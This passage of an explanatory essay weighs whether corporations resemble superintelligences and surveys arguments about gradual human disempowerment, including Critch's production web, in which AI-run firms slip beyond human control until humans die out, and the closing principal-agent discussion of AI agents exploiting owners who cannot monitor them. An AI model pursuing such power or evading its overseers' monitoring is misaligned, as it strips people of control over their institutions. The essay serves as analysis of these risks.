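Another test is whether an outsider can spot a company's mistakes. A system is *epistemically efficient* relative to a person if that person can't reliably find errors in its estimates. Share prices come close, since very few investors can predict whether a large company's price will rise or fall. Companies often do much worse. When a company announces a foolish takeover, for example, its share price can fall within minutes because investors see the mistake. The stock market is also a collective system, and it comes close to passing this test, but it has no goals to use its accuracy for.

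Companies could narrow the gap with internal prediction markets, in which staff trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product ships by June. The price is an estimate of the probability that it will. Very few companies run these markets, possibly because low estimates embarrass managers who have already promised a ship date.

A system is *instrumentally efficient* relative to a person if that person can't reliably find a better way for it to reach its goals. Companies seem to fail this test too. Employees often see a better plan than the official one, and a company's strategy can be worse than the one its chief executive would have chosen alone. Hindsight exaggerates this, because people remember the blunders they predicted and forget the ones they would have caused. But nobody has found a way to combine many people's strategies as well as prediction markets combine forecasts. Corporate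 strategy may be hard to divide among many people, as Go is and aircraft design is not.

A still more demanding property is being *cognitively uncontainable*. People cannot even list the options such a system might use, because some rely on facts or ideas that people don't have. For example, a medieval general could not have planned for an air raid. A company consists of people, so other people can usually imagine what it might do. The exception is a company whose researchers have discovered something and kept it secret.

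Companies also lack unity of purpose. A company might profit from the murder of a rival's chief executive, but the employee who arranged it would risk prison while the shareholders kept most of the gain. Managers avoid much smaller risks for the same reason, and some are lazy. *The UFAI among us*, a 2011 forum post (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), grants that a company can't rewrite the values of the people in it, but argues that companies still end up with values of their own. An employee called Joe wants money for Joe, but Apple seeks money for Apple, so Joe can't have given Apple that goal directly. One reader replied that "money for Apple" just means money for its shareholders. Another mentioned executive pay, which suggests that some executives have managed to redirect the company's money to themselves.

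### Speed and self-improvement

Engineers distinguish *throughput*, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from *latency*, the time it takes to finish one piece. Companies have very high throughput, but their latency is no better than a person's and usually worse, because their members have to coordinate. According to AISafety.info, no number of people working together could program an operating system in one minute. Companies' slow reactions are also part of the reason governments can sometimes control them.

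Self-improvement is harder to judge, because companies do some of it. Ramez Naam, a writer quoted in *When Machines Improve Machines*, gives the example of Intel, which designs chips on computers that contain its own chips. Better chips allow better simulations, which help Intel design better chips. This has gone on for decades without an intelligence explosion. One explanation is that people have done most of the thinking at Intel, and Intel can't redesign their brains.

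A defender of the comparison between companies and superintelligence has replied that the two differ only in degree. Many software firms write their own bug-tracking programs. When they improve such a program, they get better at making every later improvement, including those to the program itself. If that counts as recursive self-improvement in a machine, it should also count in a firm.

This seems right, but a difference of degree can have drastic effects here. Suppose every improvement worth $1 leads to further improvements worth *k* dollars. If *k* is less than 1, the total from a first improvement worth $1 is

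$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With *k* at 0.5 the total is $2, and with *k* at 0.9 it is $10. With *k* at 1.1 the total keeps growing until something else, such as electricity, runs out. Intel and a runaway AI could therefore be doing the same kind of thing, with *k* below 1 for Intel and above 1 for the AI. Nobody has measured *k* for a company, and it could change as machines do more of the design work.

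There is some evidence that growth makes companies less efficient. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee fell as the number of employees rose. West blamed bureaucracy. This finding fits badly with Hillis's claim that computers have removed the old limits on size, although the data covered companies of many kinds, not just those that use computers best. A large company can also make less profit per employee but have a much larger total profit to spend on lobbyists and data centres.

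### Why companies do not evolve as organisms do

Someone might expect companies to become superhuman without anybody planning it. Evolution produced the eye without a designer, and companies also compete, die and sometimes produce offspring. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that this isn't enough. The argument relies on Price's equation, a basic result in evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

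$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

The left side of the equation is the change in the average value of some characteristic, z, from one generation to the next. The right side is the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness, w, which is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. So a characteristic spreads to the extent that those who have it leave more offspring than others do. This form assumes that offspring inherit the characteristic.

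In a hypothetical population of 100 bakeries, half keep careful accounts. The careful ones leave 1.2 successors each on average, and the careless ones leave 0.8. The covariance between careful accounting and number of successors is 0.1, so if every successor copies its parent's habits, the careful share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation and reaches 98% after ten. If only half the successors copy their parent and the rest choose their accounting habits by tossing a coin, the share rises to 55% in the first generation and eventually levels off at about 59%.

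Yudkowsky thinks companies are like the second set of bakeries, or worse. Much of a company's character comes from its senior staff, and a chief executive can't be copied into a division that the company spins off. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore spread through a population over 768 generations, and later genes can build on it. Yudkowsky compares the bankruptcy of bad companies to short-lived stars burning out. The stars that remain last longer, but they don't pass this on to new stars. People, rather than selection, design the complicated features of a company, and bankruptcy only eliminates some of the designs.

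A reader objected that companies copy one another's successful ideas without having offspring. This is a serious gap in the argument, since a bakery can learn double-entry bookkeeping from a rival. But the copying may be slow and patchy. Another reader replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control decades after the engineer W. Edwards Deming and others began promoting it.

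Kuipers's claim that competition eliminates corporations that fail to guard their wealth mostly holds up against Yudkowsky's argument, because one round of bankruptcies can remove careless corporations without any inheritance. Yudkowsky's argument counts against the stronger claim that competition alone will build elaborate corporate abilities that no person designed. It would also have less force against a company whose workers were software, because software can be copied exactly.

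### Where to set the bar

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts, who have ten years and 2010 technology, at virtually every kind of task. It should also be at least about ten times as fast as the experts. The experts can come from anywhere in the world, and they can use a team of the ideal size or their single best member, whichever works better. The 2010 limit stops them from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

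A company of people with only 2010 tools can't outperform this group, because it would have to hire from the same population. The definition doesn't fully settle whether a company with newer tools could. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A company that can do this may already outperform the 2010 experts at some jobs, but to count as superintelligent it would still have to outperform them at nearly all the others.

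The conclusion also depends heavily on how high the bar for superintelligence is set. Genewein and colleagues say they set it high to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, which is the distinction at issue here. They also accept that an AI that matches experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between human-level AI and their full definition. A large company with an expert in every department comes fairly close to that description, though it is artificial in a different sense. They considered an even higher bar, which a system would meet only if adding a large group of people no longer improved its results. A company that still has good reasons to hire would not meet it.

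So the definition only shows how one group of researchers uses a word. Examining Boeing's abilities is a more useful way to find out whether it can outmanoeuvre a regulator.

### Weaker does not mean harmless

Even if the sceptics are right that companies fall far short of superintelligence, companies could still be dangerous. Tobacco companies sold a lethal product for decades using only human cunning. In the discussion of *The UFAI among us*, one participant argued that companies can't improve themselves explosively, and added that monopolies, which have come closest to doing so, tend to be among the least friendly.

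Companies are manageable partly because of the weaknesses described above. They react slowly, they face rivals and governments of similar ability, and their staff would refuse to carry out a plan that killed everyone. A superintelligent AI might have none of these limits. This weakens the argument some people make that companies are misaligned superintelligences, that humanity has survived them and even grown rich, and that superintelligent AI should therefore be manageable too. The danger from companies also does not show that the danger from AI is imaginary. Slate Star Codex observed in reply to Chiang that stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody would conclude from this that fusion power will never exist.

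Slate Star Codex accepts part of the comparison, and treats both companies and future AI as non-human optimisers. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, so in a sense Facebook knows it too, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. This problem requires only that the company be good at getting what it is paid for, not that it be very intelligent.

Much of the argument that organisations could gain most from AI also doesn't depend on their being superintelligent. An organisation that couldn't beat Kasparov at chess can still outbid a family for land or follow every bill in Congress, because those things take money and staff.

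## The case that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them

A company that can outbid a family for land still needs people to do its work and buy its products, so it has to pay wages that attract staff and make things people want. Some writers think this need is the main reason organisations serve people, and that AI could end it. They argue that organisations could then stop serving people without anyone planning it, as long as managers, investors and officials keep choosing whatever works better for their organisations.

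### A battery company without people

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described how this could happen in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology can improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a big yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but it can't make one without serving these other purposes.

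Alexander then removes the people step by step. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and tests variations on a design, replaces the inventor. Robots replace the workers, and a program that is better at running businesses replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits, so an ordinary company could make all three. Then an investment fund run by another algorithm buys out the shareholders, and the company switches from car batteries to batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. If this happened in every industry, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold only to one another. Alexander calls this an *ascended economy*. It could have excellent growth figures and open new mines and railways every year without benefiting anyone.

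The hardest step to explain is how companies could do without human customers. A company saves money when it dismisses a worker but loses money when a customer leaves, so another buyer has to replace that customer. Alexander imagines one firm that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other forever, for money or by barter, whether or not any person wanted steel.

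In an invented example, a robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. Every ten robots then supply the steel for twelve new ones, and after 50 generations one robot has become about 9,100. If a robot produces only 9 tonnes, the loop shrinks until it stops, unless an outsider keeps paying for it. Real robots also need chips, electricity and spare parts. If the two firms have to buy these with dollars, they must sell something to earn them, and some of the buyers may well be people. A loop that lasts would probably have to contain most of an industrial economy. Alexander doesn't know whether one could form, but points out that a single one would be enough.

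Alexander doubts that anyone would finance such a loop on purpose and expects humans to remain the shareholders of last resort. But companies could drift away from serving people by accident. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and the nearest consumer, and each layer spends 1% of its effort on something the next layer doesn't want, only about 37% of the effort reaches the consumer. Alexander's example of such drift is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the ocean.

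### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who credits Alexander's idea, described a more ordinary way this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's story, software companies start selling an assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies can agree on deals in moments, so they increasingly deal with one another. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it.

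People benefit greatly for some time. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become extremely cheap. Company boards can no longer tell whether the web is serving people or only keeping them happy. Courts can't help much, because the test in competition law is whether consumers have suffered, and they have never been better off. When people finally agree that the companies' goals threaten their survival, they depend on the web too heavily to switch it off. The web goes on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

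This fills the gap in Alexander's account. For a closed loop to form, purchasing managers (or programs doing that job) only have to prefer suppliers who answer in a second to those who take days. Nobody has to finance the loop, and no company has to turn away its human customers.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries have to follow. In the fastest version, software organisations trading in a new digital currency take over within about two years. All of them end the same way, and Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't matter much who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless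 example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Similarly, making one company or one AI system behave well might not change where the economy is heading.

That is a useful warning about remedies, but Critch wrote all the versions, so their similar endings aren't evidence that a real economy would end the same way.

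One way to test the story is to ask how much of an advantage a firm gets from ignoring people. Suppose that everyone earns the same return on their wealth and differs only in how much they reinvest. If the economy reinvests a fraction *s* of its income and grows by a factor *G*, an owner who reinvests a fraction *p* sees their share of the world's wealth change by

$$\frac{\text{share after}}{\text{share before}} = G^{\,p/s-1}$$

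If the economy reinvests 99% of its income and grows 10,000-fold, an owner who reinvests 95% and spends the other 5% on living well keeps 69% of their original share. On these assumptions, looking after people costs very little, and firms that don't do it will overtake the rest very slowly. An owner who spends half their income keeps only about 1% of their original share, although they end up about 105 times richer than when they started.

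This argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal returns. A company that ignores people might make decisions faster, or find ways around rules that hold its rivals back. People who care about human welfare might then invest their savings in that company because it offers higher returns, helping it win.

### Six claims about losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to states and culture. They make six claims:

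1. Economies, governments and other large systems give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken.
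4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company can use its profits to change the law and then use the new law to increase its profits.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

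The argument depends mostly on the distinction in the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues call voting, boycotts and similar acts *explicit* control. *Implicit* control comes from being needed. Someone can buy a coffee because they have money, usually from doing something useful. A government that wants to stay in power needs soldiers and police officers, who have families in the country and may refuse to fire on a crowd. Hillis's desk employee who bends an unkind rule has the same sort of influence. Most people never think of this influence as control, because no society has yet existed without it.

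The two kinds are harder to separate than the list suggests. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Voting may be different, since a pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. Much of the later disagreement is about whether votes would keep their power if a country no longer needed its voters for anything else.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. The owner who became 105 times richer but kept 1% of their share is in this position. Kulveit and colleagues give the cultural example of many Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and a wider audience than their predecessors had, but whose cultures are marginal within the modern states around them.

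In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. If a family's income doubles while AI companies bid up land and energy prices tenfold, the family may have unlimited free films but be unable to afford a flat. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI companies would get more value from the same land or electricity, and so could pay more for it.

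In relative disempowerment, organisations could gain most in the assets and goals senses while people's welfare also improved. Only absolute disempowerment requires people to end up worse off, and it needs stronger assumptions, especially about scarce resources and governments that won't step in.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a narrower argument about the incentives of employers and rulers. They think companies and states look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can make trouble for those in charge. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers were hard to replace. States build schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax.

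AI weakens the first of these reasons. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then lay off workers from the bottom of the hierarchy up. In their example, a company in 2030 can pay $10,000 a year for an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better. Eventually, a few boards might decide that their companies run best with no human employees, though Drago and Laine call this the most speculative part of their prediction.

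People often reply that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human. Most parents, for instance, would rather have a human teacher than a machine. Drago and Laine accept this, but they think nobody with money would have a reason to pay for the school.

The effect on a government's budget is easier to put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

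$$\text{maximum revenue} = \frac{L}{1+\varepsilon L}$$

*L* is the share of national income that goes to workers, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to the tax. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of national income, roughly the long-run American share, a government could raise at most 37.5% of national income. If workers' share fell to 10%, the maximum would be about 9%. The government would then need other revenue, probably from taxes on AI companies, and would lose a financial reason to care whether its citizens could earn a living.

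Drago and Laine differ from Kulveit and colleagues on who would gain most. They expect humans to control most of the powerful organisations, at least for a while, and think these people would use them to take most of the gains. The result would be extreme inequality between people. Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously an outcome in which no human is really in charge, in which case it makes more sense to say that the organisations themselves have gained.

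### What oil states show

This argument depends on the premise that institutions serve people because they need them. Drago and Laine support it with an example from ancient history. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was more plentiful, so rulers who wanted to win wars had to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. The example fits the premise well, but it is weak evidence because so many other things changed over those centuries.

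States that depend on oil revenue are a better test. A government that can sell oil abroad needs taxes less, and so has less need of citizens who earn enough to pay them. Political scientists call such countries *rentier states*. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for the ideas that low taxes and generous government spending weaken the demand for democracy and that oil money pays for repression.

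Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can easily lead researchers to attribute the effects of other differences to oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such effect, and several of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

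In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered that the harm only began in the 1970s. Before then foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil, but afterwards many governments took over the industry and kept the profit themselves. If they are right, averaging over a century or more will hide the effect. Their answer also suggests that it matters a lot who collects the money from AI. Governments may come to resemble oil states if they collect it, but if AI companies keep most of it, governments may instead face the problem of depending on those companies.

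Even among oil states ruled by autocrats, people's lives vary enormously. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one man had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality only fell from 263 to 109, and most people still live in extreme poverty. (Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Oman also live in abject poverty, which is very hard to square with these figures.)

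Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers faced a serious threat of revolt and bought their people off with public services. This supports part of the premise, because it implies that Oman's ruler did need the population's obedience. But it also implies that a state can stop needing people's taxes and still look after them. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone for long once a government had AI surveillance and armed drones.

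Norway is the most encouraging case. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per citizen. It is also one of the most democratic and prosperous countries in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway having had a stable democracy and an honest civil service long before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already quite democratic did not.

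The oil evidence supports a weaker premise than the one the argument needs. Being needed helps people, but good institutions can apparently provide some of the same benefits if they are in place early enough. The comparison is of limited use to either side, though, because oil states still need people. Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs nurses, engineers and soldiers. Even Equatorial Guinea's ruler needs human guards. AI might remove those needs as well, which has not happened in any oil state.

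### What pensioners show

Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that states neglect people who don't work. Most pensioners do little paid work and their medical care is expensive, but democratic governments spend huge sums on them, largely because they vote. In 2010 the British government gave pensioners a guarantee that few working people have, the "triple lock", under which the state pension would rise each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%.

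Pensioners may live well without working, but they have advantages that a whole population without work would lack. They paid into the system for decades, so other people feel they have earned their pensions. Many own their homes. Workers also have selfish reasons to support pensions, because their parents receive them now and they expect to receive their own later.

More importantly, pensioners live in countries that still need most of their other citizens. A government that cancelled elections to cut pensions would lose the cooperation of the workers, soldiers and officials it relies on. Kulveit and colleagues would say that pensioners' votes are powerful because everyone's votes are, partly because the state can't function without people. The example of pensioners shows that the vote can protect individuals who aren't useful, but not whether it would protect a population in which hardly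 anybody was useful.

### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether it is bad to hand decisions to AI. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an AI system that really shared their aims might make better decisions and give them more effective control over their lives. For example, a patient who follows a good surgeon's advice hasn't lost anything worth keeping.

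Kulveit and colleagues reply that every AI system could do what its user wants while society as a whole still ended up in a state that nobody wanted. A thousand companies might each have a loyal AI adviser that correctly recommends replacing the staff with AI. Together, those decisions would take away the wages that people spend at the companies. Wise advisers would probably see this coming and warn everyone, but a warning doesn't change what each company gains by going ahead. An AI adviser might also tell a citizen that the government needs drastic reform, but refuse to help organise the protest because of rules that the same government wrote.

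Another objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people could deal with these problems as they appear. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a slow loss of influence should. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up essay that defends the original argument, gives a reason to doubt this. When someone worries about the economy, others answer that the state can regulate it. They answer worries about the state by saying that culture will hold it accountable, and worries about culture by pointing to the power of money. Each answer is reasonable alone, but if AI makes all three systems rely less on people at once, each answer depends on a system that has the same problem.

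*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a special kind of company for AI agents to act through, argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) describes how this political control could fail. Elections continue and parliaments still pass budgets, but officials mostly approve what AI systems recommend. Eventually, nobody in government has the expertise to disagree. Sahoo estimates that the loss would become irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures come from Sahoo's own simulation, so they only show what follows from its assumptions. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, since skills can fade when people rely on technology for years,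 as happens with satellite navigation.

The claim that the loss of control would be irreversible is probably the weakest part of the case. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can hand over authority without losing it permanently. They might keep the right to overrule AI systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose all of these too. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain this by arguing that automated police and armies would take away revolution as a last resort, and that countries that gave up AI would fall behind those that kept it. But these claims rest on forecasts about technology and international rivalry, and the oil states provide little evidence about either.

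History also gives some reason to doubt that the powerful give up power peacefully. British kings handed over the last of their powers without violence, but only after English rebels had beheaded one king and French revolutionaries had beheaded another. If humans lost power in a similar way, it would involve violence or the threat of it at some point, and the result would look more like the AI takeover that other writers fear.

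*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may not hold. Families who lose their wages buy less, which could hurt the companies paying for AI. People who lose their jobs could still vote for a while, and might vote to block new data centres. A defender of these accounts could reply that companies would find other buyers and that no government would dare to stop while its rivals continued. Either way, for a time people could see the change and still do something about it.

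### What could replace being needed

If people stop being useful, they will need some other way to influence the organisations around them. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, which AI companies already bill for. With a 10% tax, a company that charges $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the money, so Greece or Argentina could tax an American model without having its own AI industry.

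Companies would have an incentive to under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers, which run the computers, to check the count. If that failed, the government could charge a standard rate for each type of model, much as Norway has done with oil companies. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers haven't yet worked out how to make the first two methods work. They also have no ready answer for companies that download an open model and run it on their own machines. Powerful countries might also resist, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

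Even if all of that worked, the tax would miss much of what Alexander and Critch worry about, because it applies only to final consumers. When one business sells AI services to another, neither pays the tax, so the steel company and the mining-robot company could trade forever without owing it. Irwin and colleagues chose this limit by restricting their proposal to an economy in which humans are still the main consumers.

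One attraction of a tax on consumers is that it gives the government a reason to want people to have money to spend. But if most people lived on government payments, the tax would only bring back some of the government's own money. Kulveit and colleagues have a broader worry that under any scheme of this kind, once the state provides most people's income, it has economic leverage over them and they have much less over it. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to, and Norway's history suggests this is sensible.

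Public ownership would give people a claim on AI profits that doesn't depend on their work. Alexander suggests that governments or charities could give each citizen a few shares in the automated economy, and Irwin and colleagues mention public investment funds for AI. In the tax-return example, a fund that owned all the firm's shares would be entitled to the $24 that otherwise goes to private shareholders or a foundation.

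The main doubt is whether people could keep what they were given. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back, but people could more easily lose them by selling, as many Russians did for very little when the state gave them vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Shares also don't make a company behave well. Alexander thinks that giving everyone shares would work beautifully for a time, but that automated companies would still pollute, exploit loopholes and capture their regulators to raise the value of those shares.

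Governments could also require humans to make certain decisions, or forbid AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues include such rules among their proposals but expect them to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that enforces it strictly may fall behind one that doesn't. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for individual people's interests at the speed of automated business. But the company that builds a delegate could easily be one that the delegate is supposed to bargain with.

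Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful for as long as possible. They want developers to focus on AI that makes workers more productive and to spread it widely, so that power doesn't concentrate in a few companies. This would preserve institutions' dependence on people, which none of the other proposals does. But in their account of the company in 2030, keeping humans involved slows the AI down and makes its work worse. A company in that position would have to give up profit to keep its staff, and its competitors might not.

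## The case that people will remain the final owners and customers

An automated company still has owners and customers. Many economists would say its gains must therefore end up with some person, even if they pass through dozens of other companies first.

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander uses this argument to question the essay's own forecast. He starts with a world that has people but no companies. The first company, say a bakery, can only sell to people. A mill can then sell flour to the bakery, and a toolmaker can sell millstones to the mill, but all three would fail if people stopped buying bread. People also put up the money for the first company, and if it buys shares in other companies, its shareholders own those too. Alexander concludes that every chain of shareholders should end in humans, but asks in brackets whether this is right.

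People mostly remain the final owners of companies, even when companies own each other. Suppose two companies each own 90% of the other, and people own the remaining 10% of each. When one company pays a $100 dividend, people get $10 and the other company gets $90. If each company keeps paying out what it receives, people get another $9, then $8.10, and so on until they have the whole $100. But if each company can vote its shares in the other, the managers control 90% of the votes at both. They could decide never to pay a dividend, leaving people with a claim to money they couldn't collect.

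The chain fails completely if it ends in something that nobody owns, such as a foundation. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. This doesn't worry Alexander much, because a charity with 0.1% of the world's money would steer only about 0.1% of the economy. But its share will stay that small only if its wealth grows no faster than everyone else's.

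The argument about customers is weaker because it depends on how companies began. The first bakery needed human customers, but a company that starts in 2040 could join a closed loop like the one between the steel and mining-robot firms. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was listed at more than $20 million. A seller earns nothing from such a price unless somebody pays it, so most accidental loops would probably fail. An economy could also keep serving people in increasingly silly ways. Alexander suggests that if production grows much faster than the population, the rich may end up ordering glacier water from Pluto.

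### Who really pays a company's taxes

Tax economists already trace the cost of taxes on companies to people. *The incidence of the corporate tax* (Toder, 2025) explains why the person who bears a tax may not be the one who sends the money to the government. When a government taxes companies, their shareholders earn less. Some shareholders move their savings into other investments, which pushes down returns there too. Some of the money goes abroad, so workers at home have fewer machines and their wages fall. Most of the cost falls on the people least able to avoid it.

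The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts corporate income tax among the taxes that households bear, most recently in *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). It assigns 75% of the tax to people's income from capital and 25% to their income from work. According to the Mercatus Center, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation also puts capital's share at 75%, and the Treasury puts it at 82%. The Tax Policy Center's *Who bears the burden of the corporate income tax?* uses 80%. The Mercatus Center thinks workers bear a larger share than these estimates give them, and Michel's *Have We Learned Anything New About Who Pays the Corporate Tax?* cites a review that put workers' share at between 50% and 100%. Much of the disagreement is about how easily capital can leave the country.

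In 2017, the United States cut the top tax rate for one legal type of company from 35% to 21% and gave another type a smaller cut. Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings*, compared companies of both types that were in the same industry and of similar size. They estimate that 60% of the gains went to owners, 8% to executives, 32% to other highly paid workers and none to low-paid workers. The top tenth of earners received 87% of the gains. These are short-run results, and the study excluded publicly traded companies, which include most of the large companies likely to profit from AI.

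AI profits might follow a similar pattern. Toder separates a company's normal return from its *economic rent*. The normal return is the profit investors need before they will put money into the company, and rent is any profit above that. Rent usually comes from something rivals can't easily copy, such as a patent or unusual know-how. Shareholders get most of it, but there is good evidence that top managers and other well-paid staff get some too. A company with a much better AI model than its rivals would presumably earn a lot of rent.

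None of these estimates includes a share for the company itself. Tax economists aim to divide the burden among households, so the households' portions have to add up to 100%. This makes sense when people own the company, but it means the estimates can't be evidence that organisations never gain. Suppose a foundation owned the hypothetical tax-return firm and the government abolished the firm's $6 tax. The foundation would have the extra $6, and an economist who assigned that money to households would be predicting how the foundation's board will spend it.

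### How much a cleverer agent can keep

People might legally own everything and still lose out if the AI systems managing their property kept most of the proceeds. Economists have long studied the human version of this problem, in which a *principal*, such as an owner, hires an *agent*, such as a manager, who may want something different. Whatever the agent gets beyond what would make the job worthwhile is called an *agency rent*.

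Suppose an owner wants a manager to work hard on a project. Working hard costs the manager the equivalent of $10 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. The owner can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard the manager works, so the owner offers a bonus for success. The bonus has to be at least $25, because hard work makes the manager 40 percentage points more likely to get it, and 40% of $25 is $10. With a $25 bonus, a hard-working manager collects $20 on average (80% of $25), which leaves a rent of $10 after subtracting the cost of the effort.

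A more capable manager, who can raise the chance of success to 95%, needs a bonus of about $18 and earns a rent of about $7. But if the project had a 60% chance of success with an idle manager and 80% with a hard-working one, the bonus would have to be $50 and the rent would be $30, because success would be much weaker evidence that the manager had worked. In this model, an agent can cost less if it is more capable, but it costs more if its work is hard to judge.

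The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a world where automated companies and government bodies pursue easily measured targets, such as profit, until people lose control of them. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, the extra gains agents get because the people they work for can't fully monitor them. He replied that economists have found many things that raise these rents, including hidden actions and noisy results, but that intelligence isn't one of them. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are usually modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king who needs someone to run the kingdom, and argues that it's far from obvious the king would do worse with a more capable adviser.

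*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives some support to Hanson's side. An agent whose aims differ a little from the principal's can still be worth using if it can reach opportunities that the principal can't. But it might also get into worse trouble, so the principal has to compare the situations each would face as well as how well each would decide.

But the young king has some protection, because rival nobles can expose a treacherous adviser and soldiers can arrest one. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objects that Hanson's argument depends entirely on rivals or institutions being able to stop AI agents from abusing their position. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) point out that guards and protectors have killed real kings.

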